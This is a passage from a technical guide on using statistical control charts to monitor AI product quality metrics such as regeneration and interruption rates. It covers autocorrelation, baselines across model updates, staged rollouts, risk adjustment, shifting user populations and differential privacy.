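The effect is stronger on charts that accumulate evidence, because consecutive high days add up. For an EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the running average is 1.53 times what it would be with independent days of the same spread. If σ is also estimated from moving ranges, limits meant to be at 2.94 standard deviations of the running average are actually at 1.36, and about 17% of points fall outside them even when the process hasn't changed.

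### Comparing the remedies

The analyst can fit a model such as the one above, forecast each day from the day before, and chart the forecast errors, or residuals. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary control limits apply. *SPC with correlated observations for the chemical and process industries* uses a simpler forecast, an EWMA of past values, as a moving center line.

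Residual charts can be slow to detect a lasting shift because the forecasts adapt to it. Suppose φ is 0.5 and a fault raises the rate by 1 point. The first day's forecast doesn't reflect the fault, so the residual rises by the full point. From the second day on, each forecast includes half of the rise, so the residual is only half a point higher for as long as the fault lasts. In general, after the first day, a lasting shift appears in the residuals at (1 − φ) times its actual size.

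The standard deviation of the residuals is also smaller than that of the raw rates, by a factor of √(1 − φ²), which makes up for part of the loss. A shift of one standard deviation in the daily rate becomes a shift of 1.15 residual standard deviations on the first day and 0.58 after that. A Shewhart chart of the residuals takes about 124 days to signal, compared with 44 for the same shift in independent data.

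A CUSUM chart of the residuals is much faster. Polunchenko and Raghavan point out that if the level of the process changes but its correlation doesn't, the likelihood ratio depends only on the residuals. The problem then becomes the standard one with independent data, for which CUSUM is optimal. They assume that the observed rate moves gradually to its new level and that the analyst knows φ. With φ = 0.5, each day of a lasting shift carries about a third as much information as an independent day would, so some delay is unavoidable.

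*Phase I control chart for individual autocorrelated data* (2023) cites earlier work that raised other objections to residual charts, questioning how well they perform when the model is wrong and how easy they are to interpret. For example, an engineer who sees a large forecast error still has to check whether the regeneration rate itself is high.

The analyst can instead plot the ordinary daily rate and widen the limits. For a Shewhart chart, this means dividing the moving-range estimate by √(1 − φ), or using the standard deviation of the whole baseline. *Phase I control chart for individual autocorrelated data* provides limits for first-order autoregressive data that also allow for errors in the estimated mean, spread and correlation. These limits are designed to limit the chance of any false alarm during the baseline period. CUSUM and EWMA charts need a different correction because autocorrelation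 affects them more.

**Using longer intervals.** Weekly averages are less correlated than daily rates, and they also remove the weekday cycle. Nguyen, Ahmadi Nadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart*, give the variance of an average of n successive autoregressive values:

(σ²/n) × [1 + (2/n) × Σ(n − k)φᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

For seven days and φ = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 2.43. The standard deviation of a weekly average is therefore 0.59σ, compared with 0.38σ for independent days. The correlation between successive weekly averages is only about 0.12. But a severe fault may go undetected until the end of the week, and a fault that lasts one day shifts the weekly average by only one-seventh of its size. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend aggregating data to reduce noise and autocorrelation, but warn that too much aggregation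 loses information.

The table compares these remedies for normally distributed daily rates with a known φ of 0.5. The shifts are in standard deviations of the daily rate, and the weekly figures are for a fault that starts at the beginning of a week.

| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a lasting shift of 1 | Days to detect a lasting shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, daily rates, corrected limits | about 400 | about 55 | 2.6 |
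| Shewhart, residuals | 370 | 124 | 4.1 |
| CUSUM, residuals (k = 0.5, h = 5) | 465 | about 28 | about 3 |
| Shewhart, weekly averages, limits at 2.35σ | 370 | about 27 | 7 |

For most products, a good choice would be a Shewhart chart of the daily rates with corrected limits, plus a CUSUM chart of the residuals. Weekly averages detect small shifts about as well as the CUSUM and are easier to explain.

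If no simple model fits the data, the analyst can set the chart's limit by simulating from past data. One way is to remove the weekly cycle from a year of daily rates, draw two-week blocks at random, and join them into long artificial series. The analyst then runs the chart on thousands of these series and adjusts the limit until false alarms are as rare as intended. This works for any chart, and the blocks preserve most of the correlation between neighboring days. But a year of data includes only one instance of each annual event, which is little basis for estimating how such events affect the rate.

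Menssen and colleagues compared eight ways to set limits for overdispersed counts. The ordinary limits did not keep to the intended false-alarm rate, and limits calibrated by simulation came closest to it. The calibration adjusts the upper and lower limits separately because overdispersed counts often have a long upper tail. It assumes that the groups of data are interchangeable, so it corrects for overdispersion but not for dependence between successive days.

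All of these remedies can go wrong if the baseline contains a lasting fault, because a fault can look like autocorrelation. Suppose a baseline has 30 normal days followed by 30 days on which a fault raised the rate by two standard deviations. Even if the days are otherwise independent, the estimated correlation between successive days will be about 0.5. An analyst who accepts that figure would widen the limits or build the fault into the forecasts. Analysts should therefore plot the baseline and look for steps before estimating φ.

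## Keeping a baseline when models, products and users change

A control chart compares new data with data from a stable period, but companies change their AI products every few weeks, usually on purpose. Between March 4 and April 20, 2026, Anthropic changed or reverted Claude Code's default reasoning effort, its handling of idle sessions and its system prompt on six dates. One prompt change shipped on the same day as a new model. In the last ten days of that period, the version number went from 2.1.101 to 2.1.116. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that when you build a product on a model, "the model frequently changes underneath you."

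Usage and software can change in the same week. After OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to all users in July 2026, traffic reached about twice its previous peak, according to *OpenAI优化GPT-5.6 Sol并放宽使用限额* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Within days, OpenAI had changed how it runs one of the models and temporarily lifted a usage limit for subscribers. A baseline from launch week would soon have been out of date.

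### What to do with the baseline after an update

The simplest choice is to reset the baseline and treat the new version as a new process, but this hides any harm the update did. If an update raises the regeneration rate from 5% to 5.4%, the new baseline is 5.4%. After six such updates the rate would be 7.4%, and every chart could have been in control.

Each reset also requires a new Phase I. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which designs a CUSUM chart for short factory production runs, recommends at least 100 baseline samples if the chart must meet a firm false-alarm guarantee. At one point a day, collecting them takes more than three months, and many versions don't last that long. At one point an hour, it takes about four days, which is too short to cover a weekly cycle.

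Keeping the old baseline preserves the evidence of harm, but it also produces alarms for intended changes, such as a switch to a wordier model that users interrupt more often. A change to the interface can reduce interruptions. In the Hacker News thread, Cherny defended an update that replaced the names of the files Claude Code was reading with a short summary such as "Read 4 files". Several users said they had relied on the names to notice when the agent was going wrong and stop it. If interruptions fell after that update, the reason could be that users had less information for spotting mistakes.

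Teams benefit from writing down the expected effects of a release beforehand. Anthropic's tests showed that the lower reasoning effort slightly reduced intelligence and made waits much shorter. A team could have predicted fewer interruptions for slowness and slightly more corrections, with a number for each, and then investigated if corrections rose by more than predicted.

With a rolling baseline, such as the average of the previous seven days, nobody has to decide whether to reset the baseline after an update. But the baseline also moves with a slow decline and so hides it. Suppose the regeneration rate starts at 5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a day. The previous seven days are on average four days old, so today's rate is only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points above the baseline. After 60 days the rate has reached 8%, but it is still only 0.2 points above the baseline.

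With 10,000 responses a day, the difference between one day and the average of the previous seven has a standard error of about 0.23 points, so a Shewhart chart would rarely signal. A CUSUM chart of the daily gaps would detect this drift in about two weeks. But a drift of 0.02 points a day leaves a gap of only 0.08 points, less than the chart subtracts each day. With a fixed baseline of 5%, a CUSUM chart would detect the faster drift in about nine days and eventually the slower one too.

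A rolling chart also stops showing sudden harm. A week after a bad update, the baseline contains only bad days, so the gap is zero. In *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) criticized an earlier scheme for heart surgery on similar grounds. The scheme kept updating its estimate of acceptable performance as results came in, which helps if the first estimate was poor but can let small, gradual changes go undetected.

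### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can avoid relying on past data by running the old and new versions at the same time:

1. Assign a random 5% of users to stay on the old version, and keep them there.
2. Each day, calculate the regeneration rate for both groups and subtract the old version's rate from the new one's.
3. Chart the difference, with a center line at zero or at the effect the team predicted.

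Weekends, outages and news stories affect both groups, so much of their effect cancels out. The assignment has to be random. If the company instead compares people who have installed an update with people who haven't, the early adopters may be more experienced or more demanding.

The main statistical cost is the small size of the comparison group. With a rate of 5% in both groups, the standard error of the difference is:

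√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

At 10,000 responses a day, the groups have 500 and 9,500 responses, and the standard error of the comparison is 1 percentage point, more than four times the 0.22 points of an ordinary daily chart. An equal split only reduces it to 0.44 points. At a million responses a day, a 5% group gives a standard error of 0.1 points. The overdispersed product of that size in the last section had a standard error of about 0.09 points on an ordinary chart, so if the extra variation affects both groups equally, the comparison is almost as precise and much less vulnerable to outside events. As before, the analyst should estimate the standard error by resampling users.

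The same people stay in each group, so a chance difference between the groups can last for months. The analyst can remove most of it by measuring the difference for a few weeks before the update and subtracting it from the difference measured afterward.

The company also has to maintain and host two versions, apply security fixes to both, and withhold improvements from some customers. Extra versions make debugging harder. Anthropic says that two unrelated experiments made it difficult at first to reproduce the bug it introduced in March. Comparing the versions can't reveal a fault that affects both, such as a broken server they share, so the company still needs an ordinary control chart.

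When several changes overlap, analysts can estimate the effect of each by using a separate random assignment for each one. They could estimate the combined effect by withholding all updates from a small group for three months.

### Staged rollouts

Most companies won't maintain an old version for months, but many release software in stages, and each stage provides a temporary comparison group. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix does this. In a canary test, a small random share of users or traffic gets the new release, while a randomly chosen control group gets a fresh copy of the previous version. If the release does no visible harm, everyone gets it. Netflix worries about small regressions as well as large ones because they accumulate.

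Netflix's older testing system used ordinary significance tests, which control the false alarm rate only if developers run them once. Developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early. This practice, called peeking, makes a false alarm more likely with each look. Waiting until a planned end date to test avoids the problem but leaves users with any bad release until then.

Lindon and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep the total chance of a false alarm below a set level, such as 5%, however often developers check the results. A test of a harmless release would usually run forever, so they add a stopping rule. The developer chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and the test stops once it can rule out anything larger. This rule also caps the amount of data the test needs.

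*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops a sequential test that compares counts of events, such as errors, between versions running side by side. It allows the underlying rate to change over time. A simple test of this kind uses only the version each regeneration came from. If 5% of traffic goes to the new version and the two versions are equally good, about 5% of regenerations should come from it, however busy the hour. If the new version's regeneration rate is 6% and the old version's is 5%, the new version's share of regenerations rises to 5.94%.

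The analyst can bet a notional dollar on that difference, as in the conformal tests described earlier, and stop the rollout if it grows to $20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The table shows roughly how long it takes to stop the faulty release at 10,000 responses a day, assuming the responses are independent and the analyst bets on a fault of exactly this size.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Days until the rollout stops | Responses from the faulty version by then |
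|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32 | 3,200 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 3,400 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 4,000 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 6,600 |

A 1% stage takes almost five times as long as a 5% stage and exposes users to nearly as many faulty responses. At a million responses a day, the 5% stage would take less than two hours. But some faults take time to appear. Anthropic's March bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so it could not have appeared before a rollout that reached everyone within an hour was complete. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", or minimum waits, for changes that might make the model less intelligent.

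Lindon and colleagues also argue that comparing averages is too narrow. For the delay before a video starts, Netflix cares most about the longest waits, because customers with slow connections are more likely to leave. Their test therefore looks for a difference anywhere in the distribution. For a coding agent, the average number of corrections per session might stay at one while more sessions have none and a few have ten. A test of the whole distribution could detect that, but it needs more data. In the simplest form of the method, for a single look at the data, the margin of error around each group's cumulative distribution is:

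ε = √(log(2/α) / 2n)

With 10,000 sessions per group and an α of 2.5% for each, the margin ε is about 1.5 percentage points. The two distributions must differ by about 3 points somewhere before their margins stop overlapping, and repeated checks require wider margins. An ordinary comparison of two 5% rates, with limits at three standard errors, would detect a difference of about 0.9 points.

### Self-starting charts and long-term references

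If the whole user base has moved to the new version, the analyst can use a self-starting chart, which needs no separate Phase I. It compares each new point with all earlier points since the update, then adds that point to the baseline. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) uses this approach because a fixed baseline requires a lot of in-control data.

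The performance of a self-starting chart depends on its "learning time", the period without a fault before a shift occurs, as *On Monitoring High-Dimensional Processes with Individual Observations* (2021) explains. Suppose there are τ normal days after the update and then a lasting shift of size δ. On the j-th day of the shift, the baseline already contains j − 1 faulty days, so the expected gap is:

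δ × τ / (τ + j − 1)

If the shift begins after one normal week, the gap shrinks to half of δ by the eighth faulty day. After 60 normal days, it would still be 90% of δ on that day. If the update itself caused the fault, τ is zero and there is never a gap. A self-starting chart is therefore useful for catching new faults soon after an update, but it can't detect a fault that the update introduced.

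*A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring of Multiple Stream* (2026) presents a chart for several streams of proportions. Its limits use the exact variance at each step, so they are valid from the first sample after a restart. In simulations with an in-control ARL of 370 or 500, the chart detected moderate shifts within three to seven samples.

Combining a short-term chart with a fixed long-term reference is safest. The team restarts the short-term chart after each update and uses it to look for sudden faults. The long-term chart compares the current rate with the rate in a chosen period, such as the first quarter of the year, and the team keeps a list of the changes it has accepted since. If the reference is 5% and the team accepted two updates that added 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, the expected rate is now 5.5%. The list also shows that the product has become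 half a percentage point worse by this measure, so someone can decide whether the benefits of the updates justify the increase.

The estimated effects come from comparisons between versions, and their errors add up. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 points, the sum of ten independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.3 points. After enough updates, the long-term chart can detect only large declines.

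### When the mix of users changes

A rate can change without any update at all. In Anthropic's data, new Claude Code users interrupt the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If experienced users account for 30% of turns, the overall rate is:

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 9% = 6.2%

If their share rises to 50%, the rate becomes:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 9% = 7.0%

With 10,000 turns a day, this rise of 0.8 points is more than three standard errors, so a Shewhart chart would probably signal on the first day. The model has not changed and neither group is interrupting it more often.

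Growth in the user base can hide a fault in the same way. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and says it could not separate the effects of a changing user base on turn length from those of harder tasks and a better product. Suppose experienced users start with half of all turns, and new beginners then double the total number of turns. The experienced share falls to 25%, which should lower the interruption rate from 7% to 6%. If a fault adds one percentage point to each group's rate at the same time, the overall rate stays at 7%.

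The mix of tasks changes too. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. If users corrected the agent in 12% of turns in sessions spent fixing code and 8% in other sessions, and all sessions were equally long, the decline in fixing would lower the overall correction rate from 9.3% to 8.8%.

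To remove such effects, an analyst can calculate the rate separately for each group and combine the rates with fixed weights from the baseline period. In the first example, weights of 70% and 30% give 6.2% both before and after the change in users. This works well with a few large groups, but ten kinds of task, five levels of experience and twenty programming languages already make 1,000 groups.

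### Risk adjustment

Surgeons face the same problem, because some operate on much sicker patients than others. Steiner and colleagues studied 6,994 operations at a British heart surgery center from 1992 to 1998. Of the patients, 461 (6.6%) died within 30 days. The researchers used the first two years of data to fit a logistic regression model that estimated each patient's risk of death from a standard score based on age, sex, diabetes and other information available before surgery. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

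Their risk-adjusted CUSUM chart uses the odds of death, p/(1 − p), where p is the patient's estimated risk. It tests whether the odds have risen by a factor R for everyone. If they have, a patient's probability of dying becomes Rp/(1 − p + Rp). The chart scores each outcome by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable that outcome would be if the odds had risen:

W = log[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies

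W = log[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives

The chart adds up these scores like an ordinary CUSUM. With R = 2, if a patient's risk of dying is 2.5%, death adds 0.67 to the total and survival subtracts 0.024. If the risk is about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43.

Risk adjustment changed the conclusions about particular surgeons. An unadjusted chart signaled in 1995 that trainees were doing unusually well, with a mortality rate of just 2.5%, but they had been given easy cases. An unadjusted chart also signaled that one experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after the adjustment. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 1,000 resampled baselines, the trainees' result held up well. The experienced surgeon's result was less certain, because for a short time in 1995 at least 5% of the resampled charts were above the upper limit.

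For an AI agent, each turn corresponds to a patient, an interruption to a death, and the patient's risk to the probability that this user would normally interrupt on this kind of prompt. Analysts can estimate that probability from baseline data with a logistic regression on the user's experience, the type of task and the difficulty of the prompt. A hard prompt from an experienced user would have a high expected interruption rate, so an interruption there would add less to the chart than one on an easy prompt from a beginner.

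The table gives the scores for a chart that adjusts only for experience and is designed to detect a 20% rise in the odds of interruption (R = 1.2).

| Chart and user | Expected rate | Score if interrupted | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted, new user | 5% | +0.172 | −0.0100 |
| Adjusted, experienced user | 9% | +0.164 | −0.0178 |
| Unadjusted, any user | 6.2% | +0.170 | −0.0123 |

At 10,000 turns a day, when experienced users' share rises to 50%, the unadjusted scores add up to about +4.4 a day on average, so the chart climbs until it signals. The adjusted scores add up to about −11 a day, so their running sum keeps returning to zero. If the odds of interruption really rose by 20% in both groups, the adjusted sum would climb too.

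Steiner and colleagues set their limit at 4.5, which gave an average of 9,600 patients between false alarms, or about nine years at that hospital. At 10,000 turns a day, the same interval would mean about one false alarm a day. Raising the limit by log(380), or about 6, would reduce that to roughly one a year. The surgical chart took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death. A simpler chart of observed minus expected deaths, with the same average interval between false alarms, took 485.

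The factors in the regression must not depend on how well the model performed. A worse model can make sessions longer, so adjusting for session length could hide the fault. Anthropic's rating of user expertise is assigned by a language model after it reads the transcript. The rating partly depends on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so a chart of corrections should not adjust for it. The number of sessions a user completed before the baseline period would be safer. Steiner and colleagues raise a related concern about factors that surgeons judge themselves, because a surgeon who overstates the risks will always seem to perform better than expected.

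The analyst also needs to decide which model a hard task counts toward. When a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, a senior surgeon took over and the hospital recorded the case under the senior surgeon's name. Similarly, if a product passes a task to a larger model after a smaller one has run into trouble, any interruption may count against the larger model. The analyst can avoid this by assigning each task to the model that started it.

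A risk-adjusted chart can still miss an update that makes the agent better on easy prompts and worse on hard ones, because the two changes may cancel out in the total. Wu and Apley class risk-adjusted charts with methods that monitor prediction errors, which they note can miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if overall accuracy stays similar. Their score-vector chart tracks every parameter of the regression, so it could detect a change in the effect of difficulty. Separate charts for easy and hard prompts are a simpler solution.

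### When users adapt or leave

Users also respond to changes in the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a December 2023 experiment in which 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote prompts. Participants didn't know which one they had. Those with DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than those with DALL-E 2.

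To find out why, the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for 51% of the improvement and the change in people's prompts for the other 49%. Automatic prompt rewriting did not replace this adaptation and erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3. A comparison made on the day of an upgrade could underestimate the benefit, because people are still writing prompts for the old model.

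The experiment did not test what happens when a model gets worse, but the paper's theoretical model suggests an answer. It defines quality as Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort the user puts into prompting. The user chooses the effort that maximizes Q − kx, where k is the cost of effort. This gives:

x = log(θs/k) / (θs)

Let s = 1 and k = 0.1, and suppose an update lowers θ from 0.8 to 0.6. Quality first falls from 0.875 to 0.79. The user then works about 15% harder, and quality recovers to 0.83. About half of the loss seems to have disappeared, but the model hasn't improved since the update, and the user is doing more of the work. With these values, the user puts in more effort when the model is worse. If effort were burdensome enough, the user would put in less, and quality would fall further.

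On a control chart, corrections might rise after the update and then partly fall as users learn to give longer instructions or avoid tasks that the agent now handles badly. An analyst who waits for corrections to level off before taking a new baseline would lose the evidence of the initial rise. Replaying old prompts on the new model, as Jahani and colleagues did, would measure the effect of the model change without users' adaptation. This works best for single requests with a clear scoring rule. In a conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old model's answers and may make no sense after the new model's.

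Other users leave instead of adapting. Suppose 30% of responses go to demanding users, who regenerate 10% of them, and the rest go to easygoing users, who regenerate 3%. The overall rate is 5.1%. A fault raises the two rates to 14% and 4%, and the overall rate to 7%. If two-thirds of the demanding users then leave, those who stay receive only an eighth of the remaining responses, and the overall rate falls to 5.25%. The chart is almost back to its baseline, although both groups are still getting worse service than before the fault and the product has lost a fifth of its traffic.

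To detect whether users are leaving, a company can follow everyone who was active in a fixed baseline month and chart the share who return each week. Some would leave anyway, so it helps to compare them with earlier groups the same number of weeks after their own baseline months. In a randomized comparison of two versions, the analyst should keep counting everyone assigned to each version, including those who have stopped using the product. Otherwise, a version could look better because it drove away the people most likely to complain.

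## Working within privacy limits

Several of the methods described need data about individual people. To resample by user, an analyst has to know which responses went to the same person. Risk adjustment requires data on each person's experience and type of task, and finding corrections requires software that reads what people wrote. Privacy rules, contracts and the law limit how much of this a company can do.

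### Counting, classifying and reading

Monitoring can involve three levels of access to users' data. Counting needs only a record that an event happened. Classifying means that software, usually a language model, processes a conversation and stores a label such as "correction". Reading means that a person looks at the conversation, usually to find the cause of a fault.

| What the team wants to know | Access needed |
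|---|---|
| Regeneration rate | Counting |
| Interruption rate | Counting |
| Why users interrupted | Classifying |
| Correction rate | Classifying |
| Abandonment rate | Counting to see that the session ended, classifying to judge whether the task appeared finished |
| Frustration counter | Classifying with a fixed list of patterns, which stores only a yes or no |
| What went wrong in a faulty session | Often reading |

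Some products already separate counts from content. Business customers can export Claude Code telemetry to their own systems. According to Anthropic's documentation, the detailed traces omit prompts, tool inputs and tool output unless the customer includes them through separate settings. Telemetry without this content can still be sensitive, because a named person's session times show when that person works.

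Anthropic's study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions used a model to label the sessions, then compared the labels with automatic counts from telemetry. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as writing or changing code showed code changes in the telemetry. This check doesn't require anyone to read a conversation, but it works only for behavior that shows up in the counts, so it usually can't verify labels for corrections.

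Privacy rules are most limiting when engineers need to read user conversations. In September 2025, Anthropic explained three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse. In a passage quoted by the blogger Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, the company said its privacy controls limit how and when engineers can access conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. It said this protects users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

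The same controls need not prevent a company from charting regenerations, because counting them requires no access to the text. The controls become a problem after an alarm, when someone has to find out what the bad answers had in common. Conversations that users submit as feedback help with this, as the Codex team found.

### Studying conversations in groups

Anthropic built a system called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, to study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

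1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar answers into clusters.
3. The system drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information.

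Clio recovered the known topics of about 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so most providers could afford to run it daily.

The clusters would be a poor basis for a control chart. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow or shrink when nothing has changed. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, which the system tallies. The question also needs a "nothing notable" option, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none, and the results will overstate how often things go wrong.

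Fixed categories can still be wrong. Anthropic tested how accurately Clio identifies conversation topics, and it warns against citing those results as evidence that Clio accurately judges the model's behavior or the user's emotions. A correction classifier therefore needs its own test, which requires someone to read conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this problem in a pilot with three outside research groups. The researchers could see only categories and percentages, so badly worded questions were hard to catch. They first tried their questions on the public WildChat conversations, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude data. A monitoring team could instead validate its classifier on conversations from employees or paid testers who agree to let others read them, though these people may write differently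 from customers.

**Minimum group sizes.** *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Rules like this can hide the small segments in which a local fault would be easiest to see. The faulty server group from earlier handles 80 of a product's 10,000 daily responses, and its daily regenerations rise from four to eight. If every response goes to a different person and the system hides any count below 50 people, the team can see that the segment has 80 users but not how many regenerated, on either normal or faulty days. Weekly totals would rise from about 28 to about 56, so the figure would usually appear after a full week of the fault, compared with three or four days for an ordinary daily chart.

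A count near the minimum causes a different problem. If 50 people regenerate on an average day, the count is visible on only about half of days, when it is higher. The visible counts average about 55, so an analyst who used only those days would set the baseline 10% too high.

Monitoring works better if the minimum applies to the number of people in the segment rather than the number who regenerated a response. The small count then becomes visible, which may be acceptable if nobody can tell whose actions it includes. Hiding a count doesn't always work, because readers can sometimes calculate it from the other figures. In Anthropic's example, a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% low and 29% medium frustration, so the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration. Anthropic treats such a disclosure as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person,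 small group or organization.

Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to release separately, so a fault in any one of them makes up a smaller share of the merged cluster. It plans to raise its minimums substantially for future outside studies. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot find rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A coding agent that deletes files in one of every 100,000 responses would be just as hard to find with Clio.

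Clio uses several layers of privacy protection, but none provides a mathematical guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues found that systems of this kind can still leak private details. But according to Anthropic, a privacy group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and could not.

Newer systems provide a privacy guarantee. *Urania* (2025) was the first to summarize chatbot conversations with differential privacy, and it uses only keywords that several conversations share. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes a version in which the model that writes the summaries receives only public keywords and a cluster size with random noise added. *CALLIOPE* (2026) also builds its topics from keywords, but its guarantee covers the addition or removal of one document, so the protection is weaker for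 someone with many conversations in the data.

### What differential privacy does to a chart

Differential privacy requires a published result to be almost as likely whatever any one person's data say. In the standard definition, which Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Sequential Change Detection with Differential Privacy*, apply to control charts, D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one entry. For a procedure A and any set S of possible results:

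P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S)

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. Changing one entry can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105 when ε = 0.1, and by at most about 2.7 when ε = 1.

A company can meet this requirement by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one entry can change the result. If the result is a daily count of users who regenerated a response, with each user counted at most once, Δ is 1. With ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 times that, or about 14 users.

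Privacy noise with a standard deviation of 14 events produces an error of 0.14 percentage points in a rate measured across 10,000 users. If 5% of users normally regenerate a response, ordinary sampling error is 0.22 points, and the two errors combine to 0.26 points. A CUSUM chart would then take about 14 days to detect a rise of 0.22 points, instead of the 10 it would need without the noise.

In a segment of 200 users, the same noise is 7 percentage points. The three-sigma upper limit would be near 27%, so the regeneration rate could quadruple and still stay below it. Because the noise has long tails, the chart would also raise a false alarm about every ten weeks, compared with once a year for an ordinary chart. In segments of fewer than about 4,200 users, privacy noise is larger than sampling error.

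The noise grows if each user can contribute more events. If the company counted up to 20 regenerations per user, the noise would have a standard deviation of 283 events. Splitting the data can also increase the privacy loss. When each user belongs to only one server group, charting every group causes no more privacy loss than a single chart. But if the company also splits the same users by app version and by country, the losses add up, so three splits at ε = 0.1 each give a total of 0.3.

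Strict access rules may be enough for an internal chart that only a few engineers see, since the company already holds the data. Adding noise for differential privacy is more useful when a dashboard is open to thousands of employees or when the company publishes its figures.

### Publishing a figure every day

A user who is active every day appears in every daily figure, so the daily values of ε add up. At 0.1 a day, the total is 3 after a month and 36.5 after a year. By then the guarantee is almost meaningless, since e^36.5 is more than a thousand trillion.

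To keep the total ε at 1 for the year, the company would have to use about 0.0027 a day. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 516 events, which is 5.2 percentage points among 10,000 users but only 0.05 among a million. If the company used weekly figures that counted each user once a week, the standard deviation would fall to 74 events, or 0.74 percentage points among 10,000 users.

Methods for continual release reduce the noise needed when published figures build on one another. Suppose a company publishes a running total of regenerations every day for a year. An event on the first day is included in all 365 totals, so each total would need 365 times as much noise as a single release. *Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites a 2011 article on this problem by Chan, Shi and Song. The usual solution is to publish noisy sums for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to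 256 days, and build each running total from them. The total for day 6, for example, is the sum for days 1–4 plus the sum for days 5–6. Each event then affects only nine published sums.

With ε = 0.1 for each event, the block method keeps the standard deviation of a running total at or below 360 events, compared with about 5,160 for the simple method. A company could instead add noise once to each day's count and sum the results, which gives a standard deviation of 270 by the end of the year. Blocks become worthwhile with more frequent data. For a year of hourly counts, they keep the standard deviation below about 720, while summing separate noisy counts gives about 1,320. These guarantees protect a single event, so someone who regenerates a response every day has less protection.

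Xie and Zhang use less of the privacy budget by publishing only the time of the alarm. Their version of the CUSUM chart adds noise to the threshold once, at the start, then adds fresh noise to the sum after each observation and compares the two. As long as nobody sees the sum, the privacy loss stays at ε however long the chart runs before it signals.

In the method, Δ is the largest difference between the scores that two observations could add to the sum. If ε is at least 2Δ, privacy adds almost no delay when false alarms are rare. With a smaller ε, the main term in the method's upper bound on the delay grows by a factor of 2Δ/ε. For a chart that updates after every response and looks for a rise in regenerations from 5% to 6%, Δ is log(0.06/0.05) − log(0.94/0.95), or 0.193. An ε of 0.4 would therefore add very little delay, while an ε of 0.1 would multiply the main term of the bound by 3.9.

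Here too, the privacy guarantee covers a single observation, so the effective ε for a user with 20 responses could be up to 20 times the stated value. Engineers will also want to examine the data after an alarm, and doing so uses more of the privacy budget.

### Adding noise on the user's device

In the methods described so far, the company collects the true answers and adds noise afterward. With randomized response, each user's device adds the noise before it sends anything. To achieve an ε of 1, a device reporting whether the user regenerated a response sends the true answer with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, and the opposite answer the rest of the time.

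The misclassification formula for proxies applies here, with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.73. If 5% of users regenerate, about 29% of devices report a regeneration. The analyst can correct this rate, but the corrected rate has a variance of 0.97/n, compared with 0.0475/n for true answers. The company therefore needs about 20 times as many users for the same precision, and would need about 2,100 times as many with ε = 0.1.

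The table shows the standard error of the daily rate in percentage points, for a true rate of 5%.

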